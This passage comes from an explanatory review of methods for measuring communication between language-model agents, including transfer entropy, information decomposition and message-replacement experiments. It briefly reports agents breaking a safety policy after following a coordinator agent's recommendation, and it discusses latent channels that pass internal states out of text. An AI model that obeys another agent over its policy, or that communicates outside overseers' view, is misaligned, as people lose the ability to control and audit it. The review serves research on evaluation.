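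Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for such tests in archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files. On 8 February, for example, the platform limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. The average new agent's first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0, which the researchers attribute to the limit. But the surge in token posts peaked the next day, when Ayan counted 73,750 agents making their first post. Agents that joined to collect tokens would probably have commented little even without a limit. Comparing only agents that wrote ordinary posts before and after the change would give a better estimate of the limit's effect.

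*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) uses more recent data that cover a larger part of the forum's history, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity were concentrated much as they are on human forums, and attention to posts faded similarly. These patterns describe how much agents post and where attention goes, so they could occur whether or not the comments carry information.

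*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) compared the range of ideas in different discussions. In its simulations, the average similarity between comments was 0.541 for agents with no assigned personality and 0.458 for agents with personas based on real Reddit users, compared with 0.225 for people. Discussions on Moltbook were broader than those in the persona simulation but narrower than those on Reddit.

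The same researchers ran an experiment in which 221 students held online discussions over four days. When AI agents joined in, the average similarity between the students' contributions fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. Agents with a narrow range of ideas may therefore help other participants broaden theirs. Scoring only the agents' text would not capture this effect, although a broader discussion isn't necessarily better informed.

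### Scores for teams with a task

Moltbook's agents have no common task, so teams that solve problems might be expected to use messages differently. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, represent such a team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows between them. They calculate two scores from it. The information diversity score measures how different the connected agents' responses are:

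IDS = Σ wᵢⱼ (1 − sᵢⱼ) / Σ wᵢⱼ

The similarity sᵢⱼ between agents i and j is the average of a word-based score and an embedding score. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the agents are connected within a round, across rounds or both.

The unnecessary path ratio is meant to capture wasted communication:

UPR = 1 − (necessary paths / all paths)

A path is a chain of agents along which messages can travel. The software counts a path as necessary if at least half of its agents gave the correct answer.

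Lee and colleagues tested teams of four agents on mathematics problems, with a fifth agent to combine their work. On a set of school problems, with all agents running Qwen 2.5, a fully connected team solved 85.6% and a team with an optimised graph solved 87.4%. Their diversity scores were also similar, at 0.39 and 0.44, but their unnecessary path ratios were 0.40 and 0.08. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of a difference in efficiency that final accuracy does not show.

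The ratio adds some information beyond final accuracy, mainly by showing how many individual agents were right, but it doesn't test whether their messages mattered. If three agents all solve a problem alone and ignore each other, every path between them counts as necessary. Suppose instead that three agents in a chain each hold one clue, and only the last has enough information to name the answer. Only one of the three is correct, so the full path counts as unnecessary even though the answer depended on it. Reporting each agent's accuracy before and after it reads the messages would be clearer.

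Diversity is no more reliable as a sign of quality. On algebra problems, again with Qwen, two of the four designs had diversity scores of 0.38 and accuracies of 59.6% and 59.2%, while the other two had higher diversity scores of 0.49 and 0.52 but lower accuracies of 54.2% and 50.4%. One agent in each team had instructions to propose plausible wrong solutions, which would make the responses more diverse without adding correct information.

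CORE, Pandey and colleagues' score for conversations between two models, also rewards variety. It multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how evenly the conversation is spread across clusters of similar content, the share of n-grams that aren't repeated, and the average difference in meaning between consecutive turns. It raises the last two to powers that depend on the models' usual word statistics.

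Across 5,760 conversations between small open models, casual chat with no agenda had the highest average CORE (0.247), followed by cooperative (0.163) and competitive (0.155) conversations. Pandey and colleagues interpret higher scores as better interaction, but agents working on a problem need to repeat names and stay on the subject. The cooperative prompt also told the agents to solve a puzzle without giving them one, so the scores can't show whether useful exchange raises or lowers CORE.

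### Using text scores as a first screen

Text scores are useful for finding messages that deserve a closer look, provided that the analyst allows for their errors. A few rules help:

- Remove automated payloads and exact duplicates before scoring, and report how many there were. On Moltbook, this decision changes what most of the data represent.
- Compare topicality with random parents and novelty with shuffled threads. Match them for length, position and community where possible.
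- Keep novelty and topicality separate, because a message that is new but off-topic may be spam.
- Score a short answer together with its question, or have someone read it. Otherwise, the screen will discard messages like B's "No".
- Have people check a random sample of low-scoring messages as well as high-scoring ones. If the sample contains extra messages of one type, weight the results to match the full log.
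- Avoid rewarding agents for high scores. They could raise their novelty by using synonyms, and their topicality by quoting the message they are answering.

If a message passes the screen, the next step is to find out whether it changed the receiver's forecast or action.

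## Estimating influence with a language model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, so an analyst can use one to estimate whether a message influenced the reply. If the model gives the reply a higher probability with the message in its context than without it, information may have passed from sender to receiver. The method needs only a transcript, and it can detect a connection between messages that have no words in common.

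### Semantic transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past helps to predict another's next step, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapted it to conversations as semantic transfer entropy (STE):

STE(Y→X) = E[log₂ p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(X | X⁻, Z⁻)]

X is the receiver's next message, X⁻ is the receiver's earlier messages, Y⁻ is the sender's recent messages, and Z⁻ is what anyone else has said. E is the average over all the receiver's messages. STE is a conditional mutual information about the receiver's words instead of the answer to a question.

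The calculation relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the transcript up to and including the receiver's next message, and record the probability of each token in that message.
2. Repeat this with a mask that stops those tokens from attending to the sender's recent messages. The text and the position of every token stay the same.
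3. Subtract the logarithms, add up the differences and divide by the number of tokens, which gives a score in bits per token.
4. Average the scores over all the receiver's messages.

Goodall and colleagues mask the sender's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would also change how the model processes every later message that responded to them.

In the outage example, suppose the model gives the word "backup" in A's turn 5 a probability of 0.20 with B's messages in its input and 0.05 without them. B's messages then raise that token's log-probability by log₂(0.20 / 0.05) = 2 bits. If the other four words of "It was the backup job" each have the same probability with or without B's messages, and each word is one token, the score is 2/5 = 0.4 bits per token.

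STE therefore estimates how much a message influences the receiver's words, and it can't distinguish conclusions from polite phrases. If A's report in turn 1 raises the probability that B's reply begins with "Great" from 0.05 to 0.40, that word scores 3 bits, more than the correct diagnosis does.

### Higher scores in worse conversations

Goodall and colleagues calculated STE for 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. STE averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. But the persuader's score did not predict whether the listener donated (p = 0.84).

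Conversations in which the persuader explained how the donation worked had STE scores 0.39 standard deviations lower. Yet each additional explanation was associated with about 28% higher odds of a donation. Personal stories were associated with a larger drop in STE, of 0.51 standard deviations. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such content is self-contained, so it does little to predict what the listener says next.

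The reasoning is sound, but the data support it only weakly. The comparison is between whole conversations that did or didn't use a strategy, not between individual messages. Longer conversations have more room for any given strategy, and their average STE may be lower simply because STE fell between the start and the middle of conversations.

If A had answered the disk report in the outage example with "Thanks, that's helpful", a model might have predicted those words just as well from any report. B's message would then score close to zero, even though it gave A the 1 bit needed to identify the cause.

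High scores can also be a bad sign. Goodall and colleagues analysed 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change. STE from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones. They attribute the higher scores to therapists confronting and directing clients, which makes the clients' replies predictable, instead of following the client's lead as good therapists do. Only 23 sessions were low-quality and their scores varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

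In another experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 debates between two speakers, generating all 20 turns of each debate in one response. There were no separate agents, and both speakers' lines came from the same context, so neither had private information to give the other. STE still averaged between 0.45 and 0.54 bits per token, depending on whether the prompt described the speakers as flexible or rigid. A positive score means that one speaker's lines help predict the other's, which is true of any coherent script.

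### Dividing information between several sources

When several agents write to the same receiver, their messages may overlap, or may be useful only in combination. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. In Chu and Shen's connector example, the information is purely synergistic because the type ordered and the type delivered each give 0 bits about whether they match, but together they give 1 bit.

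An analyst can measure how much each source reveals alone and how much both reveal together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that this gives three equations with four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a definition for one of the unknowns. Goodall and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that the two sources reveal alone.

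They applied this to student essays, treating two premises as the sources and the claim they support as the target. In one essay, the claim was that dancing is important in every culture, and the premises were that dancing shows a culture's civilization and that people dance to entertain themselves. Separately, the premises made the claim easier to predict by 3.76 and 3.86 bits per token. Together, they made it easier by 4.74 bits per token. The redundancy is therefore 3.76, the unique parts are 0 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.88 is synergy.

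Across 325 claims, two premises together provided 1.34 bits per token, less than the sum of what each provided alone (1.66). Premises therefore overlapped more than they complemented each other. The overlap grew with more premises, and the information per premise fell from 0.73 bits per token with two to 0.48 with four.

The table shows the average redundancy and synergy for each method. For the shuffled version, Goodall and colleagues paired each claim with premises from other essays.

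| Estimating model and method | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, unused premises deleted | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, shuffled premises | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unused premises masked | 6.36 | −0.09 |
| Phi-3-mini, unused premises deleted | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| Mistral 7B, unused premises deleted | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Premises that support the same claim have much more redundancy than random ones, as expected, but random premises have more synergy than real ones. Goodall and colleagues explain that when neither premise predicts the claim alone, any remaining effect of having two texts in the context counts as synergy. Positive synergy is therefore not evidence that a writer or a team of agents combined two facts. The choice of model also affects which quantity is larger. Redundancy is twice the synergy for Llama, while synergy is seven times the redundancy for Phi.

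The synergy estimate also depends on how redundancy is defined. When Goodall and colleagues tried an alternative definition that counts overlap only where the premises change the prediction in the same direction, average synergy fell from 0.32 to 0.15. In their example with the highest synergy, one premise made the claim harder to predict (−0.78) and the other made it slightly easier (0.30). The formula would set redundancy to −0.78, but they report it as 0. Using −0.78 would reduce the synergy from 2.61 to 1.83. Riedl and Rosas point out that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

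The masked row also raises doubts about STE, which relies on masking. With masks, each premise appeared to provide over 6 bits per token instead of about 0.8. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to the length of the masked sequence, and argue that length can't affect STE because both of its conditions use sequences of equal length. But the masked premise scores also come from comparing sequences of equal length. More likely, the model predicts unusually badly when most of the preceding text is present but hidden.

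The same problem could inflate STE whenever the sender wrote most of the context, as a persuader may have done early in a conversation, when the persuaders' scores were highest. All three estimating models showed the large gap between persuader and listener, but all three used masks, so their agreement doesn't rule out this problem.

### New information and wasted tokens

Gorle, Yadav and Weissman (2025), in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, score each response by what it adds to the conversation, instead of its effect on the next speaker. They define two measures:

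- Information gain per turn is the new information, in bits, that a response contributes.
- Token waste ratio is the fraction of the response that is redundant given the conversation so far.

Gorle and colleagues link the measures with data-processing arguments, which rest on the principle that reworking data can't add information about its source. The more of a response reworks the conversation, the less room it has for new content. For example, a 100-token response with a waste ratio of 0.8 has only 20 tokens left for new content. Gorle and colleagues also define an upper limit on how much information a turn can contribute in a two-way conversation.

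Gorle and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all now old models. Information gain declined over the turns unless something new entered the conversation. Waste rose when the models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling. All the models stayed well below the theoretical limit, and the researchers attribute this to repetition and forgetting.

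In a further test, asking unrelated questions in a series didn't reduce the information gain compared with asking each one without any history. This is reassuring about the models, but it also means a conversation can score well by repeatedly changing the subject. Like word novelty, the measure therefore needs a separate check on relevance.

An agent can get new information from a partner that has private documents. In one experiment in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), a small model summarised documents for a large one. The summaries carried more information about the documents when the large model could ask follow-up questions, but they did not improve further after two rounds. A team could plot information against the number of rounds to decide when to stop talking.

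### Coordination without messages

Even a measure that works perfectly on behaviour may attribute coordination to messages that didn't cause it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten agents that couldn't send messages. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or the others' guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

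Agents that all search in the same way will usually fail. If the target is 234 and all ten guess 23, the total is 230, which is too low. If they all then guess 24, the total is 240, which is too high. To win, some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to consider what the others might do. For each pair of agents, he estimated synergy, which is the information about their next guesses that is available from their current guesses together but not from either one alone.

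Estimates of synergy from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with several baselines:

- Shuffling the guesses among the agents within each round removes any lasting roles.
- Rearranging short blocks of rounds breaks the connection between earlier and later guesses.
- Simulated agents that each follow the feedback with the same fixed search strategy show what happens without any coordination.

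About 32% of groups had significant synergy compared with shuffled data, when chance alone would produce about 5%. To pass another test, a group's total error had to predict its own next value better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses did. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually, although the combined result was significant.

The simulated agents are the most demanding baseline, because shuffling can't rule out that the real agents were merely reacting to the same feedback. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and adjusted for the simulated agents' behaviour, only the groups told to consider others still showed synergy (p = 0.025). When he removed a simple time trend instead, those groups were the only ones that didn't show it (p = 0.991), which he attributes to sparse data. No condition passed both tests, so it is unclear how much of the synergy went beyond reacting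 to the feedback.

The success rates are simpler evidence that agents can complement each other without talking. The simulated agents won only when the target was a multiple of the group size. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60–75% of their games, depending on the condition, and groups of Llama 3.1 70B won 53–61%. Some of those wins may have come from random variation in the agents' guesses. Riedl also cites research in which groups of people reliably solved the same task by gradually taking on different roles.

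No message could have caused the synergy, which matters more to an analyst than where it came from. The agents shared a task, a prompt and a feedback signal, as most teams of agents do. If a team that can talk shows the same patterns, the analyst needs a no-talk baseline like Yao and colleagues' before attributing them to the conversation.

### Other reasons why a reply is predictable

A shared prompt can also inflate STE. Suppose both agents are told to check the backup job, and each mentions it in turn. One agent's message will make the other's easier to predict, although both were following the same instructions. Including the receiver's prompt and private files in the model's context helps, because STE then counts only how much the message improves the prediction beyond what those texts provide.

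Gradual change over time is a common cause that is harder to notice. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) measured ordinary transfer entropy between software agents that had trained in separate runs and never met. Each agent made fewer random moves as training went on. A standard test against shuffled data falsely found influence between 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced the false positives to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

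These were game-playing agents rather than language models, but conversations also drift. Two agents that both become briefer and more polite as a job nears its end could appear to influence each other. Shuffling within short stretches of a conversation would be a fairer baseline than shuffling all of it, but it isn't a complete solution. In a version of one game with four learning agents, the false positive rate was still 9.8%.

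Copying is a form of influence, but it need not convey anything about the task. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that models talking to Claude Haiku drifted towards its habits, including its use of boldface and its phrases for ending a conversation. Over the turns, wording became more repetitive while similarity in meaning stayed level or fell. STE would count the borrowed phrases as flow from Haiku to its partner. Scoring only the tokens that state a fact, conclusion or action would reduce how much borrowed phrases and polite replies add to STE.

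Finally, the model that estimates the probabilities usually isn't the agent that wrote the reply. Goodall and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.2 3B to analyse text by GPT-5-nano. A small model may assign a reply a low probability because it can't follow the reasoning, or miss the significance of a fact that the agent understood. In the study of document summaries, changing the estimating model shifted all the estimates by a fixed amount but didn't change the trend across summarising models. STE's main comparisons also had the same direction with all three estimating models. In the essay results, however, some quantities did depend on which model estimated them.

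Comparing conversations scored by the same model is therefore safer than interpreting a single score. When an agent's weights are available, the analyst can use the agent's own model with its full context, which removes most of the mismatch. The score would still be a prediction about existing text, so the analyst would need to change a message to establish that it caused the reply.

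## Removing and replacing messages

An experimenter can test whether a message caused a reply by running the receiver again with the message removed or replaced and everything else kept the same. If the receiver's behaviour doesn't change, the message made no difference in that situation, however much information it contained.

### Signalling and listening

This test relies on a distinction between signalling and listening, which comes from research on agents that learn to communicate by trial and error, starting with symbols that have no meaning. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) say that an agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Most measures at the time detected only signalling.

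In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, two agents exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. Each agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, as if the agent were announcing its plan. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original symbols could no longer influence the other agent, yet they predicted the sender's actions about as well as before. In the smallest games, the score for how well symbols predicted actions was 0.198, compared with 0.202 in normal training.

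The relationship was a by-product of the agents' design, in which the same internal layers produced both the action and the symbol. When the researchers used a separate network for each, the score fell to 0.028. They also varied the symbols sent to agents that had trained normally. This had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The receiver could predict the other agent's action almost as well from the payoffs alone. Positive signalling therefore "gives no guarantee of communication" (*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, 2020).

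### Four versions of a message

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* sets out a test of listening for agents built on language models. The experimenter gives the receiver the same question, context and settings each time, but varies the message:

- No message.
- A message from another example, which the same sender wrote about a different question in the same test. It should be about as long as the real one.
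- A message the receiver writes to itself about the current question, using as much computation as the sender used.
- The real message.

Suppose that the receiver's accuracy under these conditions is 60%, 64%, 70% and 72%.

| Message | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | | |
| From another example | 64% | 4 points | Having any message |
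| From the receiver to itself | 70% | 6 points | Extra thinking about this example |
| Real | 72% | 2 points | The other agent |

The real message gave a gain of 12 points over no message, but 10 of those points were available without hearing anything from the other agent about the question. Comparing only these two conditions would therefore overstate the benefit of communication.

The last 2 points measure what the other agent added, which can be less than what the receiver used. The receiver may have relied on the sender's reasoning throughout, even though it could have done the same work itself. But it can't reproduce the sender's private information. In the outage example, B can't write itself a message containing A's log, so any gain from the log will appear only in the last row.

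The difference in accuracy between receiving the real message and receiving one from another example can also overstate the benefit of communicating, because the wrong message may mislead the receiver. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different facts needed to answer science questions. The agents were diffusion models, which write an answer by repeatedly revising a draft, and the researchers trained a channel for passing their internal states. Accuracy was 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the real one and 46.8% with one from another example. The real message therefore raised accuracy by only 8.2 points over no message. The other 26 or so points of the 34-point difference between the real and wrong messages came from the wrong message lowering accuracy, which is good evidence that the receiver used the content.

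The effect of replacing a message also depends on which example the replacement comes from. Over many outages like the one A and B faced, B would name the right cause two thirds of the time without hearing from A. If B instead received and believed A's report from a randomly chosen outage, its accuracy would still be two thirds. If the experimenter always chose an outage with a different cause, B's accuracy would fall to one half. Gazzaev and colleagues chose examples with different answers where possible, which makes the wrong message easier to detect in the receiver's behaviour but also more harmful.

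### Agents that pass internal states

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* applies the four conditions to LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass each other their key-value caches instead of text. A key-value cache is the set of numbers that a model stores about the tokens it has already processed. The study defines five measures:

- Positive signalling is the information in the message about a chosen fact, here whether the sender's own answer was right.
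- Positive listening is the difference between the receiver's predicted next tokens with the real message and with none.
- Causal influence of communication is the same difference between the real message and one from another example.
- Content-attributable gain is accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with one from another example.
- The self-substitution gap is accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with the receiver's own.

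In the constructed case above, the content-attributable gain is 8 points and the self-substitution gap is 2.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test and model | Real message, compared with none | Message from another example, compared with none | Content-attributable gain |
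|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, receiving a cache about another question lowered accuracy by about 6 points compared with no message, and receiving one about the right question recovered about 5 of those points. The receiver therefore used the content, but the overall effect of the message was near zero. On MATH-500, a message about a different problem was enough to produce more than half of each model's gain.

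The self-substitution gaps were −2.00 points for the smaller model on GSM8K, +6.67 for the smaller model on MATH-500, and +10.00 for the larger model on MATH-500. The last gap implies that the larger model did no better with its own message about the problem than with no message, although a message about a different problem raised its score by 8 points. That would be strange, but chance may well explain it, because the result comes from a single run on 40 problems, where 10 points is four problems.

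Large changes in the receiver's predictions didn't reliably come with changes in accuracy. One reason may be that the reported comparison covers only the first token of the reply. These models reason at length before they answer, so the first token comes long before a useful fact would matter.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS on larger samples, with 500 questions in each of five runs. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the difference between the right cache and a mismatched one was within 2.8 points for all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested. They chose that margin because LatentMAS's developers had reported it as the average gain over text communication. The 5.17-point gain in the earlier study exceeds this margin. The two studies used different questions and settings, but the larger samples make a small effect more credible.

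A channel that has only a small effect on these benchmarks may still be able to transmit content. When only the sender had the facts needed to answer, the 8B receiver's accuracy was 100% with the real cache and 23–25% with a cache containing irrelevant facts. Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare three channels. LatentMAS, which relays the whole cache, worked almost perfectly on Qwen3. KVComm, which relays the cache from only some of the model's layers, transferred part of the content. The researchers detected no transfer of example-specific content through C2C, which translates one model's cache into a form another model can read.

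### Messages that override correct answers

Replacing a message with one about another question shows whether the content matters, but not which part of it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a message's conclusion instead. One agent drafted an answer with its reasoning, and a second agent, the receiver, got this draft along with its own evidence and gave the final answer. The study tested five receivers on five benchmarks, four about reading passages and one about writing database queries.

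The researchers first found the questions that each receiver answered correctly from its evidence alone in at least two of three runs. Showing the original draft made the receiver's answer wrong for 297 of these 2,667 questions (11.1%). The rate was 32% for the most affected combination of receiver and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

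The 11.1% figure understates how often a wrong draft misleads a receiver, because many of the drafts were right. On the database benchmark, BIRD, the drafts for 92 questions were wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 17 of these questions correctly without a draft, but answered 11 of those 17 (65%) incorrectly when given the wrong draft.

The researchers then had another model rewrite each draft to reverse its conclusion, making wrong drafts right and right drafts wrong. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores on HotpotQA and LBMusique, two benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

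| Benchmark and original draft | No message | Original draft | Reversed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| LBMusique, wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| LBMusique, right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

Scores moved toward the new conclusion in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested. But the rewritten drafts shared only 60–73% of their wording with the originals, because the reasoning had to change to fit the new answer. So the receiver could have been following the answer, the argument or both.

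Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, to isolate the effect of the answer. They tested these edits on questions the receiver could answer alone. The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong.

| Receiver | LBMusique | HotpotQA | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
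| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

Altogether, the receivers followed the edited conclusion in 50 of 505 cases, so a wrong conclusion can be enough to change an answer, but usually it wasn't. The rest of the edited draft still supported the right answer, so a receiver could notice the contradiction. Drafts that are wrong by mistake tend to have reasoning that fits their conclusion, and may be more persuasive.

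A wrong draft can also contain useful reasoning. Kimi's wrong drafts on LBMusique helped a receiver on 22 questions, and for 86% of those questions the right answer appeared in the draft's reasoning. Scoring a message only by its conclusion would miss this.

The receivers didn't seem to adopt errors because they came from a teammate. On HotpotQA, they were about equally likely to adopt an error whether the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, an unverified tool, or nobody. Telling them to put the evidence first made no significant difference either.

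### Replaying a recorded game

An experimenter can also test messages in a long interaction by replaying each decision with a different message. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026) had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player chose action A or B. In half of the matches, each player could send a one-sentence message before choosing. Players switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs were also higher with messages in all four games.

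To see what the latest message contributed, the researchers replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages. They kept the history of the game fixed, changed only the current message, and recorded the model's probabilities for A and B. From these they calculated expected switching, the chance that choices in two consecutive rounds would differ:

E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

p is the probability of choosing A in one round, and q is the probability of choosing A in the next. If both are 90%, the expected switching rate is 18%.

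The table shows how much, in percentage points, five kinds of message reduced expected switching compared with no message. A negative number means more switching. The unrelated text was "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides."

| Message shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
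| Player's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Partner's message, shown as the player's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

The unrelated text steadied Falcon slightly more than the partner's message did. On Qwen, it had more than half the effect of the partner's message. Qwen was just as steady when the message shown under its partner's name was its own, so there is little sign that it was learning its partner's intentions. However, the two players may have written similar messages, which would also explain this result.

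Presenting the unrelated text as the partner's message increased switching in all four models, so the unrelated text is a misleading baseline if used alone. Granite's real messages appear to reduce switching by 10.2 points compared with the unrelated text, but they had almost no effect compared with no message.

Messages may still have been useful to Granite, whose switching fell by 73.5 points over whole games. The replay measured only the effect of the latest message, and the fixed history already included the effects of earlier ones. Rerunning the rest of the game after changing a message would capture later effects, but each rerun would also introduce new random choices.

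### Making a fair comparison

A replacement should match the original message's length, format and style as closely as possible, or the receiver may react to differences in these instead of the content. Gong and colleagues kept the reversed drafts within 5% of the original length on four benchmarks, but their reversed drafts for HotpotQA were 26% shorter than the originals.

Replacing a message with a neutral one in the same format can help separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving any message. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), an agent received a recommendation from a coordinator before choosing an action governed by a safety policy. The agent broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with a neutral one and 1.0% with no message. The comparison with the neutral message suggests that content accounts for about 16 percentage points of the increase,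 whereas a comparison with no message would put it at about 20.

A receiver may also fail because the replacement is unlike anything it normally sees. Lowe and colleagues warned that setting messages to zero after training can make a neural network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, on medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Testing with zeros alone would have made the cache's content look important. Masking by category may have a similar effect, since a text with its reasoning blanked out is also unusual.

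Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a message. In the outage example, A gives the same report about the network in turns 1 and 3. If only one of these turns is removed, B still has the other, so each seems to have no effect when tested alone, but B loses 1 bit when both are removed. Testing every combination of messages would reveal this. That takes 8 runs for three messages but 1,024 for ten, so in a long conversation it is more practical to remove every statement of one fact together. A reply may also repeat the fact, as a summary by B might, and would have to be removed too.

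Random variation between runs can look like influence. Suppose a receiver has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly whether or not it sees a message. If an experimenter runs it once with the message and once without, it will be right without the message and wrong with it 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse will happen equally often. Repeating each condition shows how much change to expect by chance. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token, may not remove this variation. Gong and colleagues used a temperature of zero, but correcting wrong HotpotQA drafts raised GPT-4o mini's score by 22.7 points in their main experiment and 29.7 in another run.

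*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of the receiver's possible answers when it received the original message and when the message was removed or its tokens were shuffled. Using probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling answers. For a small Qwen3 model, 5.70% of messages changed the receiver's preferred answer from wrong to right, and 1.20% did the reverse.

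Reporting both rates is better than reporting only their difference, because a message that changes many answers can have an average effect near zero. When Gong and colleagues' receivers had their own evidence, messages lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points because the help and harm nearly cancelled out. The same kind of message can also be harmful in one task and essential in another. The recommendations led Zhu's agents to break the policy in tasks where a safe action was already available. In tasks where the agent needed the coordinator to tell it how to make a required check, the real message raised the safe completion rate by 74.2 points compared with silence.

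Finding that messages cause harm is not enough reason to block them. On three of Gong and colleagues' benchmarks, removing wrong drafts improved GPT-4o mini's results by 1.7 to 10.9 points, but removing correct ones lowered them by more than 20 points. A filter would break even on BIRD only if 66% of the drafts it removed were wrong. On a benchmark where only 13% of all drafts were wrong, that figure would be 94%.

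## Testing agents that each hold part of the answer

Replacing a message shows whether it affected its receiver, but not whether the agents told each other everything they needed to. To test that, an experimenter can divide the facts among the agents in advance, so that they need to share facts to work out the right answer and the experimenter knows what each agent lacks.

### Building the task

The method has four steps:

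1. Choose a question with a known answer and list the facts that settle it.
2. Divide the facts among the agents and ask each one to answer without any messages. If an agent succeeds alone, the task doesn't require exchange.
3. Give all the facts to a single agent, whose score is the full-information baseline. If this agent fails, the task may just be too hard for the model, and a team's failure would be poor evidence about communication.
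4. Let the agents talk, and compare their score with the other two:

share of possible gain = (score after talking − score alone) / (full-information score − score alone)

In the outage example, A or B alone would name the right cause half the time, and an agent with both logs would always name it. A team that is right in 80% of outages therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain.

The single agent should have the same model, tools and opportunity to reason as the team members, unlike the lone builder in the block-building task.

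### Hidden profiles

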